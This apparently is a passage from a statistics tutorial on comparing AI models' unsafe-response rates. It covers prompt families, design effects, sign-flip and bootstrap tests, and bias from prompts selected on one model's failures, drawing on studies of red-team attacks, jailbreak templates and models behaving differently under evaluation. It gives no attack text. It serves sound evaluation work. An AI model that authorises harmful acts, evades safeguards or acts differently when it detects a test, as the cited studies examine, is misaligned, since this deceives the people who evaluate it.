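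Even a million responses per prompt would leave the second result at a 7 to 3 split and a p-value of 0.34, but more prompts would help. If 70% of the prompts in the target population favour B by 20 points and the rest favour A by 20, then 100 prompts with 24 responses each would typically give a z of about 3.3 for the broader question, and 2,400 prompts with one response each would give about 5.4. All three designs need 2,400 responses from each model, but 2,400 distinct red-team prompts are much harder to write than ten.

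Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, trained models on different sets of written principles and tested whether each model, acting as an agent, would authorise a harmful act. They used ten prompts and collected 240 responses per model to nearly every prompt. They compared models on a single prompt with chi-square or Fisher's exact tests. To compare models overall, they calculated the difference in rates for each prompt and applied a paired t test to the ten differences, explaining that "ten prompts are not 2,460 independent observations".

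One of their comparisons on Mistral Large closely resembles the invented example. A version trained to be subordinate to human authority authorised the harmful act in 82.9% of responses, compared with 78.2% for a version trained only to be helpful. The subordinate model's rate was 29 percentage points higher on a prompt about a contaminated lot but 17 points lower on one about consumer data. Shuffling responses within prompts would give a z of about 4.4, but the paired t test on the ten prompts gave p = 0.30.

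An evaluator who treats prompts as the unit can still find large, consistent differences. On Qwen3.5-35B, the subordinate version authorised the act in 63.0% of responses, against 8.5% for a version trained on principles of virtue. The subordinate version did worse on all ten prompts, and the t test gave a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻⁷. With ten prompts, the smallest p-value a sign-flip test can give is 2/1,024, or about 0.002. The t test's much smaller p-value depends on the assumption that the differences are normally distributed, which ten prompts are too few to confirm.

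Another pair of models had similar average rates but may differ on individual prompts. Del Pinal and colleagues also trained a version on only a short instruction to be virtuous. Its overall rate was 8.7%, compared with 8.5% for the version trained on the full principles (p = 0.91). But the short version's rate was 5 percentage points higher on one prompt and 11 points lower on another, and each difference was significant on its own. Ten independent tests would produce two or more such results by chance about 9% of the time, so this is only a hint that the models differ.

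Many evaluations draw just one response per prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen compared the label of one response to each prompt with the most common label among all 20 responses to that prompt, pooled across temperatures. The two labels matched 92.5% of the time. A majority label from three responses matched 95.1% of the time, and one from ten matched 97.8%.

When Larsen fixed the temperature, single responses matched the majority of five 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 but 90.3% at temperature 1.0. These figures slightly overstate the agreement, because the single response was always one of the five.

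The instability was also concentrated in certain subjects. For 89% of the 112 prompts that Larsen's keyword search classed as copyright requests, no single label covered at least 80% of the responses. None of the 15 prompts about self-harm was that unstable. Repeated responses therefore add much more information on some prompts than on others.

Single responses can differ from the majority verdicts on 7.5% of prompts without making the unsafe rate wrong by 7.5 points. If a model has a 40% chance of responding unsafely to each prompt, a single response will often differ from the majority verdict, but the share of single responses that are unsafe will still be close to 40%. Majority verdicts based on many responses would put the unsafe rate near zero. So to compare average rates, an evaluator should apply the sign flips to each prompt's average marks, not its majority verdict.

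### Tests that detect any change in the output

The sharp null is even stricter when it covers the full text of the responses. Two models can have the same chance of an unsafe response to every prompt and still use different words, so rejecting the hypothesis that their texts have the same distribution does not show that one model is safer.

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* proposes a test of this kind, which can also compare two variants of a model. The evaluator draws several responses from each variant and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The test measures how similar the first variant's responses are to one another and how similar they are to the second variant's. It rejects the null hypothesis if the two sets of similarities differ more than they usually do after random shuffles of the responses.

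The test's measure of difference can't be negative, so it can't show which model is safer. Suppose one model refuses every dangerous request in a single sentence, and another refuses with an explanation and a helpline number. The test could give a tiny p-value even though neither model ever gave an unsafe response. Swapping the names of the two sets would change the result only slightly, and only because the test uses the first set as the baseline.

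A non-significant result does not show that the models are equally safe either, because the test can detect only differences that affect the similarity scores. Those scores might barely change if one model gives a single dangerous answer among a hundred refusals, or if it gives a correct quantity where the other gives a wrong one in otherwise identical instructions.

Such a test is useful after an update because it can detect changes that nobody thought to look for. To find out whether the update made the model less safe, the evaluator still needs a judge to mark each response as safe or unsafe, and then has to compare the unsafe rates.

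## Prompts that are related to one another

Ten responses to one prompt give much less evidence about other prompts than ten separate prompts do. A similar problem arises when the prompts are alike. If model A has a weakness around one dangerous procedure, it may fail on twenty rewordings of the same request, and a test that treats the twenty prompts as independent counts one weakness twenty times.

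### Why outcomes move together

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that benchmark builders generate their prompts from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families. A model that handles a scenario badly tends to fail however the prompt is worded, and a template that gets past a model's safety training often works for many different requests. Red-teamers reuse tricks that work, so prompts by the same author resemble one another. In a conversation, each turn includes everything before it, and a model that has already given part of an unsafe answer may be more likely to give the rest.

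Translations are related in the same way. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, studied whether models refuse more requests when a note announces a safety test. They gave four models 399 requests in six languages with five notes, which produced 47,880 responses. All of these responses come from the same 399 requests, and Garg and colleagues warn that treating them as independent would make the standard errors too small. They used McNemar's test only within one model and language, where each request appears once per note. For regressions that combined languages, they grouped the responses by original request. The judge's mistakes were also concentrated in a few requests. In Telugu, a native speaker checked 320 of the judge's labels and disagreed with 68, and four requests accounted for 46 of those disagreements.

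Relationships between prompts matter when a claim extends beyond the listed prompts. A new list would add or drop whole families of related prompts at a time, so the result could change much more than it would with unrelated prompts.

### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the results of two prompts picked at random from the same family. It is 0 when results within a family are no more alike than results from different families, and 1 when every prompt in a family gives the same result.

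The variance of an average includes the covariance between every pair of prompts. In a family of m prompts, each prompt has m − 1 relatives, and each of these adds ρ times the variance of a single result. Compared with independent prompts, the variance is therefore larger by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect, and it is the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative. With 25 prompts per family and a within-family correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample size is 29% of the number of prompts. If the design effect is 4, the true standard error is twice the one calculated for independent prompts, and a test at the 0.05 level that assumes independence has a false positive rate of about 33%.

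To compare two models, the evaluator has to calculate ρ from the paired differences Dᵢ, because the correlation between one model's results can be misleading. If both models fail on every prompt in one family, each model's results there are identical, but the differences are all zero, so the family adds no noise to the comparison. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, had four models answer each of 120 prompts five times. The correlation within prompts was 0.258, so the 2,400 responses were equivalent to about 407 independent ones for estimating an overall rate. The study did not apply this correction to comparisons between models, because all four had answered every prompt, which made those comparisons more precise.

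*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* applied the design effect to paired differences on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. For nine pairs of neighbouring models on a leaderboard, it checked whether the test was long enough to detect a gap of the observed size 80% of the time. The test was too short for four of the pairs when questions were treated as independent, and for six when each subject was treated as a family. Even a tiny correlation matters when families are large. With about 860 questions per subject, a ρ of 0.01 gives a design effect of 9.6.

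### Three ways to analyse families

Suppose the 200 prompts in the earlier invented example came from ten families of 20. The table splits the 30 discordant pairs by family.

| Family | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A unsafe | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| Only B unsafe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
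| Difference | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −3 | 14 |

Model A still has 14 more unsafe responses than B, a gap of 7 percentage points. McNemar's test on the individual prompts gave a p-value of 0.016. But 15 of the 22 prompts on which only A's response was unsafe came from three families of related prompts.

The evaluator adds up the differences within each family, then runs the sign-flip test on the family totals. Eight of the ten totals are nonzero, so there are 256 sign patterns to check. Fifty of them give a total of at least 14 in either direction, for a p-value of 0.20. Because all the prompts in a family get the same sign, the test allows any relationship between them. It assumes that the families are independent of one another and that, under the null hypothesis, the two models' full sets of results in a family are exchangeable.

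**Resampling whole families.** The bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary by drawing new samples from the data. The version for families is called the cluster bootstrap:

1. Draw ten families at random with replacement, so that some may appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep every prompt in each drawn family, with both models' results, and recalculate the gap.
3. Repeat this about 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.

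In the example, this gives an interval of about −1.5 to 15.5 points. The interval for independent prompts was 1.7 to 12.3.

**The clustered standard error.** Miller gives a formula for the standard error when questions come in groups. For paired differences, it can be written as

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ over families [ Σ within the family (Dᵢ − D̄) ]² ),

where D̄ is the average difference. The evaluator subtracts D̄ from every difference, adds up the results within each family, and squares each family's total. The sum of these squares is 76.4 in the example, so the standard error is √76.4/200, or 4.4 points, and the 95% interval is 7 ± 8.6. The standard error for independent prompts was 2.7 points. Squaring the ratio of the two gives a design effect of 2.6, which corresponds to a ρ of only 0.086. The 200 prompts are therefore worth about 76 independent ones.

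Miller calculated clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on real tests. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it was 1.9 times as large. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.1 times as large. These ratios are for the scores of single models, and the ratios for differences between models could be smaller or larger.

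All three methods assume that the families are independent of one another. The bootstrap and the clustered standard error also need enough families to show how much families vary. Cai, Kim and colleagues (2021) write in *On the Implementation of Approximate Randomization Tests in Linear Models* that fewer than forty is conventionally considered small, and that the usual clustered standard error is known to perform poorly below that number. A common adjustment multiplies the standard error by √(G/(G − 1)), where G is the number of families, and replaces 1.96 with a larger value from the t distribution. With ten families, this adjustment widens the interval from 7 ± 8.6 to 7 ± 10.4.

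### BioDisclose's 24 scenarios

Zhu and colleagues used two of these methods in BioDisclose, whose 480 prompts present 24 scenarios in 20 ways each. The detailed-or-worse rates were 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 21.5% for GPT-5.6-Sol. If the prompts were independent, and ignoring the pairing, the standard error of the 12.3-point gap would be

√(0.092 × 0.908/480 + 0.215 × 0.785/480) = 2.3 points.

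The gap would then be 5.4 standard errors from zero, with a p-value below one in ten million. Pairing the prompts would change this result only slightly. The published counts don't show how many prompts both systems failed on, but the counts for each subject area limit the paired standard error to between 1.8 and 2.5 points.

Zhu and colleagues instead calculated the difference between the two systems' rates in each of the 24 scenarios. These differences still average 12.3 points because every scenario has the same number of prompts. A bootstrap over scenarios gave a 95% interval of −21.0 to −2.9 points for Claude minus GPT. The sign-flip test over scenarios gave a p-value of 0.036 after a Holm correction for the ten comparisons among five systems. The uncorrected p-value was therefore about 0.012.

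The interval implies a standard error of about 4.6 points and a design effect between 3.5 and 6.3, so for this comparison the 480 prompts provide as much information as roughly 76 to 137 independent ones. Claude is still ahead, but its true advantage could be as small as 3 points.

The gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro was slightly larger, at 12.5 points. If the prompts were independent, the gap would be 3.9 standard errors from zero, but the scenario-level test gave p = 0.056. The bootstrap interval for the gap, −24.0 to −0.4 points, just excludes zero. The two methods can disagree in close cases for the same reason that a confidence interval and McNemar's test can.

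The correlation within scenarios also varied between systems. Zhu and colleagues' intervals for the separate rates imply a ρ of about 0.36 for Gemini, whose failures were concentrated in certain scenarios, and 0.03 for DeepSeek, whose failures were spread almost evenly. An evaluator therefore can't safely use a value of ρ from an earlier study of other models.

The analysis depends on the scenarios being independent. Zhu and colleagues tried to make them distinct by requiring each to have a different misuse objective and having a second reviewer check for overlap. They did not draw the scenarios at random, and they caution that their intervals don't reflect variation across all possible biomedical misuse requests.

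### Checking every pattern in FDE-Bench

With few enough families, a computer can check every sign pattern. Ding, Zhan and colleagues (2026) did this in *FDE-Bench*, which tests a different skill, setting up software so that it runs reliably. They gave seven models 136 tasks from 14 families, such as repairing a failed installation or adding an alert. Tasks in the same family share some structure, so they flipped the signs of whole families, which gives 2¹⁴ = 16,384 patterns.

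Gemini 3.6 Flash completed 102 tasks and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite completed 72. Of the 16,384 possible patterns, only 24 gave a gap of 30 or more tasks in either direction, so p = 0.0015. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 99 tasks, three fewer than Gemini 3.6 Flash. A gap at least that large occurred in 9,728 patterns, so p = 0.59. The original plan was to draw 20,000 patterns at random, which is more than the number of possible patterns.

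### Too few families

A sign-flip test on five families can't reach the 0.05 level, and with six it can do so only if every family favours the same model. BioDisclose has four framings. GPT gave 17 more detailed-or-worse responses than Claude in role-play, 17 more in academic framing, 12 more in historical framing and 13 more when the prompt broke the request into steps. All four differences favour Claude and are similar in size, but flipping whole framings gives p = 2/16, or 0.125. To generalise to new framings, an evaluator would need to test more framings, because adding scenarios can't bring the p-value below 0.125.

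Economists often face this problem, for example when they have data on many people from only a few villages or schools (*Randomization Inference*, 2024). The method that Cai and colleagues describe flips the signs of whole clusters (groups such as families). It can work with as few as six clusters at the 0.05 level, or five at the 0.10 level. But it assumes that the true difference is the same in every cluster and that each cluster's average is close to normally distributed. According to *Combining Clusters for the Approximate Randomization Test* (2025), the averages are close to normal if no cluster is negligibly small and the dependence within each one is weak. Twenty rewordings of one request may all succeed or all fail, so their average can be far from normal.

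Some evaluators with few families report a family-level analysis only as a secondary check. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) did this in a pilot study of whether models behave differently under evaluation. The pilot had 840 trials but only 20 items, and the planned full study would have 480. Until more families are available, an evaluator can report the difference for each family and limit the conclusion to the families in the test.

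### Unequal families

When families differ in size, the evaluator has to decide how much each one counts. Suppose that A fails on 12 more prompts than B in a family of 60, while B fails on one more prompt than A in each of six families of 10. A's unsafe rate is 5 percentage points higher if every prompt counts equally, but B's average rate is 5.7 points higher if every family does. Counting prompts equally suits a list in which large families represent more common kinds of request. Counting families equally makes more sense if a family is large only because its author found it easy to write variations.

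Ding and colleagues gave every task equal weight, so a family of 18 tasks counted six times as much as a family of 3. Cai and colleagues multiply each cluster's average by the square root of its size, which is a compromise between weighting every task equally and weighting every cluster equally. The evaluator should choose the weights before seeing the results.

A very large family also makes the analysis less reliable. *Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019) shows that a related sign-flip test is valid as the number of clusters (here, families) grows, if the sum of the clusters' squared shares of the data shrinks towards zero. With G equal families, this sum is 1/G. For the 14 families in FDE-Bench it is 0.085, about the same as for 12 equal families. If one family supplies half the prompts, the sum is at least 0.25, the value for four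 equal families.

### When prompts share both a goal and a template

Every prompt in BioDisclose shares a scenario with 19 other prompts and a template with 23. Flipping the signs of whole scenarios accounts for the shared scenarios but not the shared templates. Merging all families that have anything in common, to account for both, would put all 480 prompts in a single family, because every scenario uses every template.

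The right grouping depends on what the evaluator wants to generalise to. For new scenarios presented in the same 20 templates, the templates are fixed and the scenarios are the families. For the same scenarios in new templates, the templates are the families. To generalise to both, the evaluator can extend the clustered variance, which adds up the products of (Dᵢ − D̄) for every pair of prompts in the same family, by including pairs that share either a scenario or a template:

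variance = V(scenario) + V(template) − V(prompt).

V(scenario) and V(template) are the variances clustered by scenario and by template, and V(prompt) is the variance if prompts are treated as independent. We subtract V(prompt) because both groupings include the pairing of each prompt with itself, which would otherwise be counted twice. The estimate is reliable only if both groupings have a reasonable number of families.

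The gap between Claude and GPT varied across the four framings by no more than would be expected by chance. This suggests that the scenario matters more than the framing, but four framings are too few to establish this, and each contains five different templates.

The scenarios also belong to six subject areas. Claude did better than GPT in four of them, tied in one and did worse in human gene editing. Flipping whole subject areas gives p = 6/32, or 0.19, so the evidence that Claude would also do better in other areas of biomedicine is weak. The test over scenarios is more appropriate if the conclusion covers only further scenarios in the same six areas.

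*A Modified Randomization Test for the Level of Clustering* (2021) presents a test of whether the chosen groups are independent. The test is meant for checking a grouping the researcher has already chosen, not for choosing one. When applied to a published experiment, it detected dependence between the groups the original researchers had used.

Some prompt lists don't record which prompts are related. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) infers groups from the prompts' embeddings and finds fewer groups than prompts on widely used benchmarks. Using these groups is better than assuming that every prompt is independent. But two prompts with similar meanings won't necessarily cause the same models to fail, and two with different meanings may use the same trick. It is easier and more reliable to record each prompt's scenario, template and author when the prompt is written than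 to infer groups later.

### Does grouping waste data?

Reducing the 480 results to 24 scenario rates still uses all 20 responses from each scenario and doesn't change the estimated gap. Extra prompts in a family reduce the noise in that family's average, but *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) shows that results from one group, however many, can't provide more information than 1/ρ independent results. When models in that study rated the same item ten times, the ten ratings provided as much information as between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

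In the invented example, ρ is 0.086, so a family can never be equivalent to more than about 12 independent prompts, and a family of 20 is equivalent to 7.6. Adding 200 prompts by doubling the size of each of the ten families would raise the effective sample size from 76 to 92, while adding them as ten new families of 20 would raise it to 152.

Grouping prompts by family reduces statistical power when the prompts within families are independent. With few families, the sign-flip test can produce only a limited set of p-values and the clustered standard error is a noisy estimate, so the evaluator may miss a real difference that a prompt-level test would detect. This loss is fairly small with 24 families but severe with six. Few families also give a poor estimate of ρ, so it is risky to analyse prompts separately just because that estimate is close to zero. In BioDisclose, the design effect is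 too large to ignore.

The extra wordings also let an evaluator compare framings. Every BioDisclose scenario appears in all four framings, so the evaluator can compare them within each scenario, and differences in difficulty between scenarios cancel out. The objection is correct if the claim is only that one model did better on these 480 prompts, because the evaluator is then not generalising to other scenarios and can analyse the prompts separately.

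## Prompts chosen with one model in mind

Grouping prompts by family corrects the margin of error but not the bias from a list that puts one model at a disadvantage. Suppose a red-teamer attacks model A, saves the prompts that worked, and sends them to model B. B will probably fail on fewer of them than A did, even if the two models are equally safe.

### How prompts get onto a list

A convenience sample is a set of prompts that an evaluator uses because they are easy to obtain, such as a published list. It may contain too many requests of one kind and none of another, so the conclusion covers only similar prompts. But if nobody considered A's or B's responses when choosing the prompts, the choice gives neither model a systematic advantage.

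Prompts written while attacking A limit the conclusion and also bias the comparison. The red-teamer reads A's replies and rewords each request until A complies, so the final wording fits A's weaknesses. Chouldechova and colleagues call an attack "direct" if the attacker developed it on the model under test and "transfer" if the attacker developed it on another model. These prompts are therefore direct attacks on A but transfer attacks on B. Keeping the unsuccessful prompts doesn't remove the bias, because the red-teamer based each rewording on A's earlier replies.

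Keeping only the prompts on which A failed biases the comparison even if nobody wrote them with A in mind. Some of those failures were bad luck and would not happen again. Results selected for being extreme tend to be closer to average when repeated, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

Unequal effort also biases the comparison. An attacker who makes ten times as many attempts on A will find more of A's weak points, and most of the successful prompts will be ones that work on A. The attacker's skill matters too. In FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which ran the same attacks on four models, expertise raised the number of reusable attacks about tenfold for some of them.

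Evaluators also use prompts that drew unsafe responses from a third model. Such a list doesn't favor A or B unless the third model resembles one of them more than the other. If the third model was A's predecessor, A has probably inherited some of its weaknesses.

### Two equally safe models

An invented pool of 1,000 prompts shows the size of the bias. Model A has a 50% chance of failing on each prompt in one half of the pool and a 10% chance on each prompt in the other half, so its average unsafe rate is 30%. The same is true of model B, but the prompts that are hard for B are unrelated to those that are hard for A.

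The evaluator runs A once on the whole pool and keeps the prompts on which A fails. On average, these include 250 of the 500 harder prompts and 50 of the 500 easier ones. If the evaluator runs A again on these 300 prompts, A will fail on about 125 + 5 = 130 of them, or 43%. B will fail on 30% of them, as it does on the whole pool.

| Prompts used | A's unsafe rate | B's unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
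| All 1,000 | 30% | 30% |
| The 300 on which A failed, counting that failure | 100% | 30% |
| The same 300, with both models run afresh | 43% | 30% |
| Equal numbers from A's failures and B's failures, with both run afresh | 37% | 37% |

Counting A's original failures makes the comparison worthless. The prompts were chosen because A failed on them, so every discordant pair counts against A. With 20 such prompts, the typical split is 14 to 0, which gives a p-value of about 0.0001.

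A fresh run removes the bad luck, which reduces A's rate from 100% to 43%. It leaves a gap of 13 points because the evaluator has kept more of the prompts that really are hard for A. If θ is A's chance of failing on a prompt and m is the average of θ over the pool, A's expected rate on the kept prompts is

E[θ²]/E[θ] = m + Var(θ)/m = 0.30 + 0.04/0.30 = 0.433.

The bias therefore grows with the variation in θ and would be zero if every prompt were equally hard for A. A stricter filter also increases the bias. For example, if the evaluator keeps only prompts on which A failed twice in a row, A's rate on a third run is 48%.

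The sign-flip test can't detect this problem. In the fresh run on 300 prompts, about 91 discordant pairs go against A and 51 against B, which gives a p-value of about 0.001. The test would reject at the 0.05 level for about a fifth of lists with 50 prompts, three-quarters of lists with 200, and nearly all lists with 500. These rejections are correct as claims about only the listed prompts, since A fails on them more often, but they are wrong about the pool, and collecting more prompts in the same way makes the wrong conclusion more likely.

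Developers face the same problem when they test a fix. Suppose a team collects 300 prompts that drew unsafe responses from its current model, trains an update, and runs the prompts on the updated model. If the update changed nothing, the unsafe rate would still fall from 100% to 43%. To measure the effect of the update, the team has to rerun the prompts on the old model too. Even then, the comparison is biased against the old model if the updated model has different weak points.

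The example assumes that A's weak points are unrelated to B's, but real models often share some. If the two models' chances of failing have the same spread and a correlation of r across prompts, B's failure rate on A's list is 30 + 13.3r percent. The bias is then 13.3 × (1 − r) points, which is 6.7 points when r is 0.5. If both models have the same chance of failing on each prompt, fresh runs remove the bias completely.

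### Collecting attacks on both models

In the example, the evaluator can restore the balance by taking half the prompts from A's failures and half from B's. On fresh runs, A fails 43% of the time on its own half and 30% on the other, and B's rates are the reverse. Both models average 37%, compared with 30% on the pool, so the list still overstates how often each model fails, but it no longer favours either one.

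The balance depends on how many prompts come from each source. If the attacker makes nine times as many attempts on A as on B and combines the successful prompts, the rates after fresh runs are 42% for A and 31% for B.

Equal sourcing works here because A and B have the same spread of θ. Suppose instead that B has a 30% chance of failing on every prompt. Which prompts it fails on is then random, so selecting those prompts doesn't raise its failure rate on new runs. On a list with equal numbers of prompts from each source, A's rate is still 37% but B's is 30%, although the two models are equally safe on the pool. Equal sourcing also can't equalise human effort if the red-teamers know one model much better than the other.

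A safer approach, when possible, is to keep every prompt the evaluator tried, including those that broke neither model. This removes selection by outcome, but it does not help if the red-teamers wrote the prompts in response to one model's replies.

Reporting the results separately for each source makes the bias visible. In the example, A would be 13 points worse on the prompts from its own failures and 13 points better on those from B's, so readers would know not to trust either figure alone. If B did better on both halves, selection would be a much less likely explanation, because the prompts from B's failures should put B at a disadvantage. Each half has fewer prompts, so its result is less precise. The evaluator also needs a record of where each prompt came from. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that such problems are often impossible to correct afterwards without very detailed logs.

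### The Anthropic red-team transcripts

One of the largest public collections of attacks has been used both in a live comparison and, later, as a fixed list. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how 324 crowdworkers carried out 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models. Each worker held an open-ended conversation with a model and tried to make it behave badly. After every turn the worker saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one, and at the end rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

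The workers attacked twelve models, covering four types in three sizes each. The first type was a plain language model, and the second had a prompt asking it to be helpful, honest and harmless. The third produced sixteen replies and showed the worker the two that a scoring model rated least harmful. The fourth was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards replies people prefer. Ganguli and colleagues assigned workers to models at random and did not tell them which model they had. The workers adapted their attacks to the replies of the model they were attacking.

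Anthropic had previously found in fixed tests that the prompt asking for harmlessness was an effective safety measure. In the live attacks, however, models with that prompt were not significantly harder to break than plain ones. Live attackers can try another approach after a refusal, which a test with fixed prompts doesn't allow.

Although workers were assigned models at random, 17,739 of the 38,961 attacks were against a single configuration, the largest model with the harmlessness prompt, because Anthropic needed the data to train its scoring model. The third and fourth types depended on that scoring model, so some of these attacks must have taken place before those types existed. If workers became more skilled over time, a comparison of all the attacks could mistake their improvement for a difference between the models. An analyst could avoid this by comparing only conversations from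 periods when workers could have been assigned either model. About 50 workers also produced some 80% of the attacks, so the results depend heavily on the habits of a few people.

Live testing also takes a lot of work, because each new model needs new conversations. Reusing old attacks takes much less. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024), a standard set of safety tests, includes the Anthropic attacks and uses a language model to judge the responses. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Anthropic Red Team* records results from the HELM leaderboard for 995 items and 81 models, and describes the transcripts as a "static item bank".

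All 81 models get the same items, but the attacks don't adapt to their replies. The workers were attacking other models, so the transcripts are close to a convenience sample for comparing two of the 81. They may still favour one of the two. A model that shares the weak points of Anthropic's 2022 models would do worse than one with different weak points. A model trained on the transcripts, which have been public since 2022, would do better on them without necessarily being safer elsewhere. Stanford AIMS Lab also lists the test as saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to separate the best models.

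A comparison between one of the 81 models and one of the original twelve would be much less fair. The people talking to the original models adapted to them over several turns and could pick the worse of two replies each time, whereas the later models are given only the prompts recorded from those conversations.

### System cards and earlier models' failures

A developer that wants a difficult test has good reason to collect prompts that its existing models failed. But this puts those models at a disadvantage when the developer compares them with a new one.

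OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. OpenAI had other models write the prompts and instructed them to defeat earlier GPT models. GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol refused less often than Astra, which OpenAI describes as "expected" for that reason. The gap therefore combines any real improvement with the effect of how the prompts were chosen, and a confidence interval for each model can't separate the two.

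Half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. This tests whether Astra had learned to refuse only familiar kinds of attack. The comparison with Sol is still unfair, because these prompts were also meant to break earlier models.

OpenAI also tested the models with attackers that adjust their strategy over several turns, and Astra again did better. This is stronger evidence because the attackers respond to each model's own replies. Some bias may remain, because OpenAI derived the attackers from its internal red-teaming, and their strategies may work best on the models its staff tested in it.

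The choice of prompts affects the unsafe rate even more than it affects comparisons between models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports harassment results for two kinds of prompt. On difficult conversations, built around cases that existing models had handled badly, 17.8% of GPT-5.5's responses were unsafe. On a sample of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's turns would potentially break the harassment policy. The first rate is more than 300 times the second. Both can be correct, but only the second is an estimate of how often users would see the problem.

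To get the second figure, OpenAI took recent conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking, removed identifying details, and had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each. As a check, it did the same with GPT-5.4 Thinking and found that the new replies broke the rules at a different rate from the originals in real use. OpenAI says such estimates can have significant biases, and that users' requests and its own processing change over time. An evaluator should therefore compare new replies from one model with new replies from the other, rather than with the replies users originally received.

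Even when both models generate fresh replies, the conversations are not neutral between them, because GPT-5.5 writes only the last reply. Users wrote their messages in response to GPT-5.4 Thinking, and anyone trying to get around its safeguards had been adapting to that model.

### Reweighting to a target population

If some kinds of prompts are too rare on a list, an evaluator can give them more weight. The weight for each kind is its share of the target population divided by its share of the list.

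Suppose 150 of 200 prompts are about hacking and 50 are about fraud. Model A's unsafe rate is 10 points higher than B's on hacking and 10 points lower on fraud, so its overall rate is 5 points higher. In the target population, 30% of harmful requests are about hacking and 70% are about fraud. To match this population, each hacking prompt gets a weight of 0.30/0.75 = 0.4 and each fraud prompt a weight of 0.70/0.25 = 2.8. With these weights, A's overall unsafe rate is 4 points lower than B's.

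After reweighting, the answer depends mainly on 50 prompts. With weights w, the effective number of prompts is roughly (Σw)²/Σw², which is 96 here, so reweighting cuts the effective sample size by about half. If the list contained no fraud prompts, no weighting could show how the models respond to them.

This kind of reweighting corrects only for features that the evaluator has recorded. If the evaluator kept the prompts because A failed on them, the same bias may be present within every subject. In the pool of 1,000 prompts, A's failure rate on a fresh run could be 43% for both hacking and fraud, and no weighting of the two would bring the overall rate down to 30%.

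To correct for selection by A's failures, the evaluator has to weight each prompt by 1/θ, where θ is the prompt's chance of getting onto the list. The 250 harder prompts on the list get a weight of 2 and the 50 easier ones a weight of 10, so each group counts as 500 prompts, as it did in the pool. Both models' weighted failure rates are 30%.

The evaluator rarely knows θ. They can estimate it by running A many times on each prompt, but a prompt with a 10% chance of causing a failure has a 35% chance of causing none in ten runs, which would make its estimated weight infinite. Prompts on which A can't fail never get onto the list, so weighting can't account for them, even if B would fail on some of them.

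### How much selection would explain the result

Many evaluators inherit a list of prompts with no record of how the prompts were chosen. They can't correct for the selection, but they can calculate how strongly it would have to favor one model to explain the result. The statistician Paul Rosenbaum developed a method for this in 1987, for studies that match treated people with similar untreated people.

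*Sensitivity Analysis for matched pair analysis of binary data* (Hasegawa and Small, 2017) describes a sensitivity analysis for McNemar's test. The method assumes that hidden differences between the two people in a pair change the odds of treatment by at most a factor of Γ (gamma). When Γ is 1, treatment is effectively random within each pair.

The same calculation can be adapted to a list of prompts. If two models are equally safe on average and nobody selected the prompts, a discordant pair is equally likely to go against A or B. Suppose that selection raises the odds against A by at most a factor Γ. The chance that a discordant pair goes against A is then at most Γ/(1 + Γ). With b pairs against A and c against B, the one-sided p-value is at most

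P(X ≥ b), where X is binomial with b + c trials and probability Γ/(1 + Γ).

This is the exact one-sided McNemar test when Γ = 1. The table gives the bound for 30 pairs against A and 10 against B.

| Γ | Highest chance that a pair goes against A | Upper bound on the one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.0011 |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.035 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

The result remains significant at the 0.05 level up to a Γ of about 1.58, so selection could have raised the odds against A by as much as 58% and still not explain the result. For the 22-to-8 split in the earlier 200-prompt example, the limit is only about 1.3.

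For scale, *Complex Discontinuity Designs Using Covariates* (2020) studied Chilean pupils who repeated a school year and found an effect that remained significant up to a Γ of 1.34. Hasegawa and Small cite a limit of about 6 for a classic study of heavy smoking and lung cancer.

Whether 1.58 is reassuring depends on how the prompts were chosen. In the pool of 1,000 prompts, keeping only the prompts that A failed and running both models again gave a split of 91 to 51, so selection raised the odds against A by a factor of 1.78. At that value, the bound on the p-value for the 30-to-10 split is 0.10. Selecting prompts this way just once could therefore account for a result that looked very strong under McNemar's test.

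An evaluator who has prompts from attacks on both models can estimate Γ instead of guessing it. In the example, the odds that a discordant pair goes against A are 1.78 on the prompts from A's failures and 1/1.78 on the prompts from B's failures. The estimate of Γ is the square root of the first odds divided by the second, which is 1.78. This method assumes that selection affects both models equally, an assumption that fails when one model has a wider spread of θ than the other.

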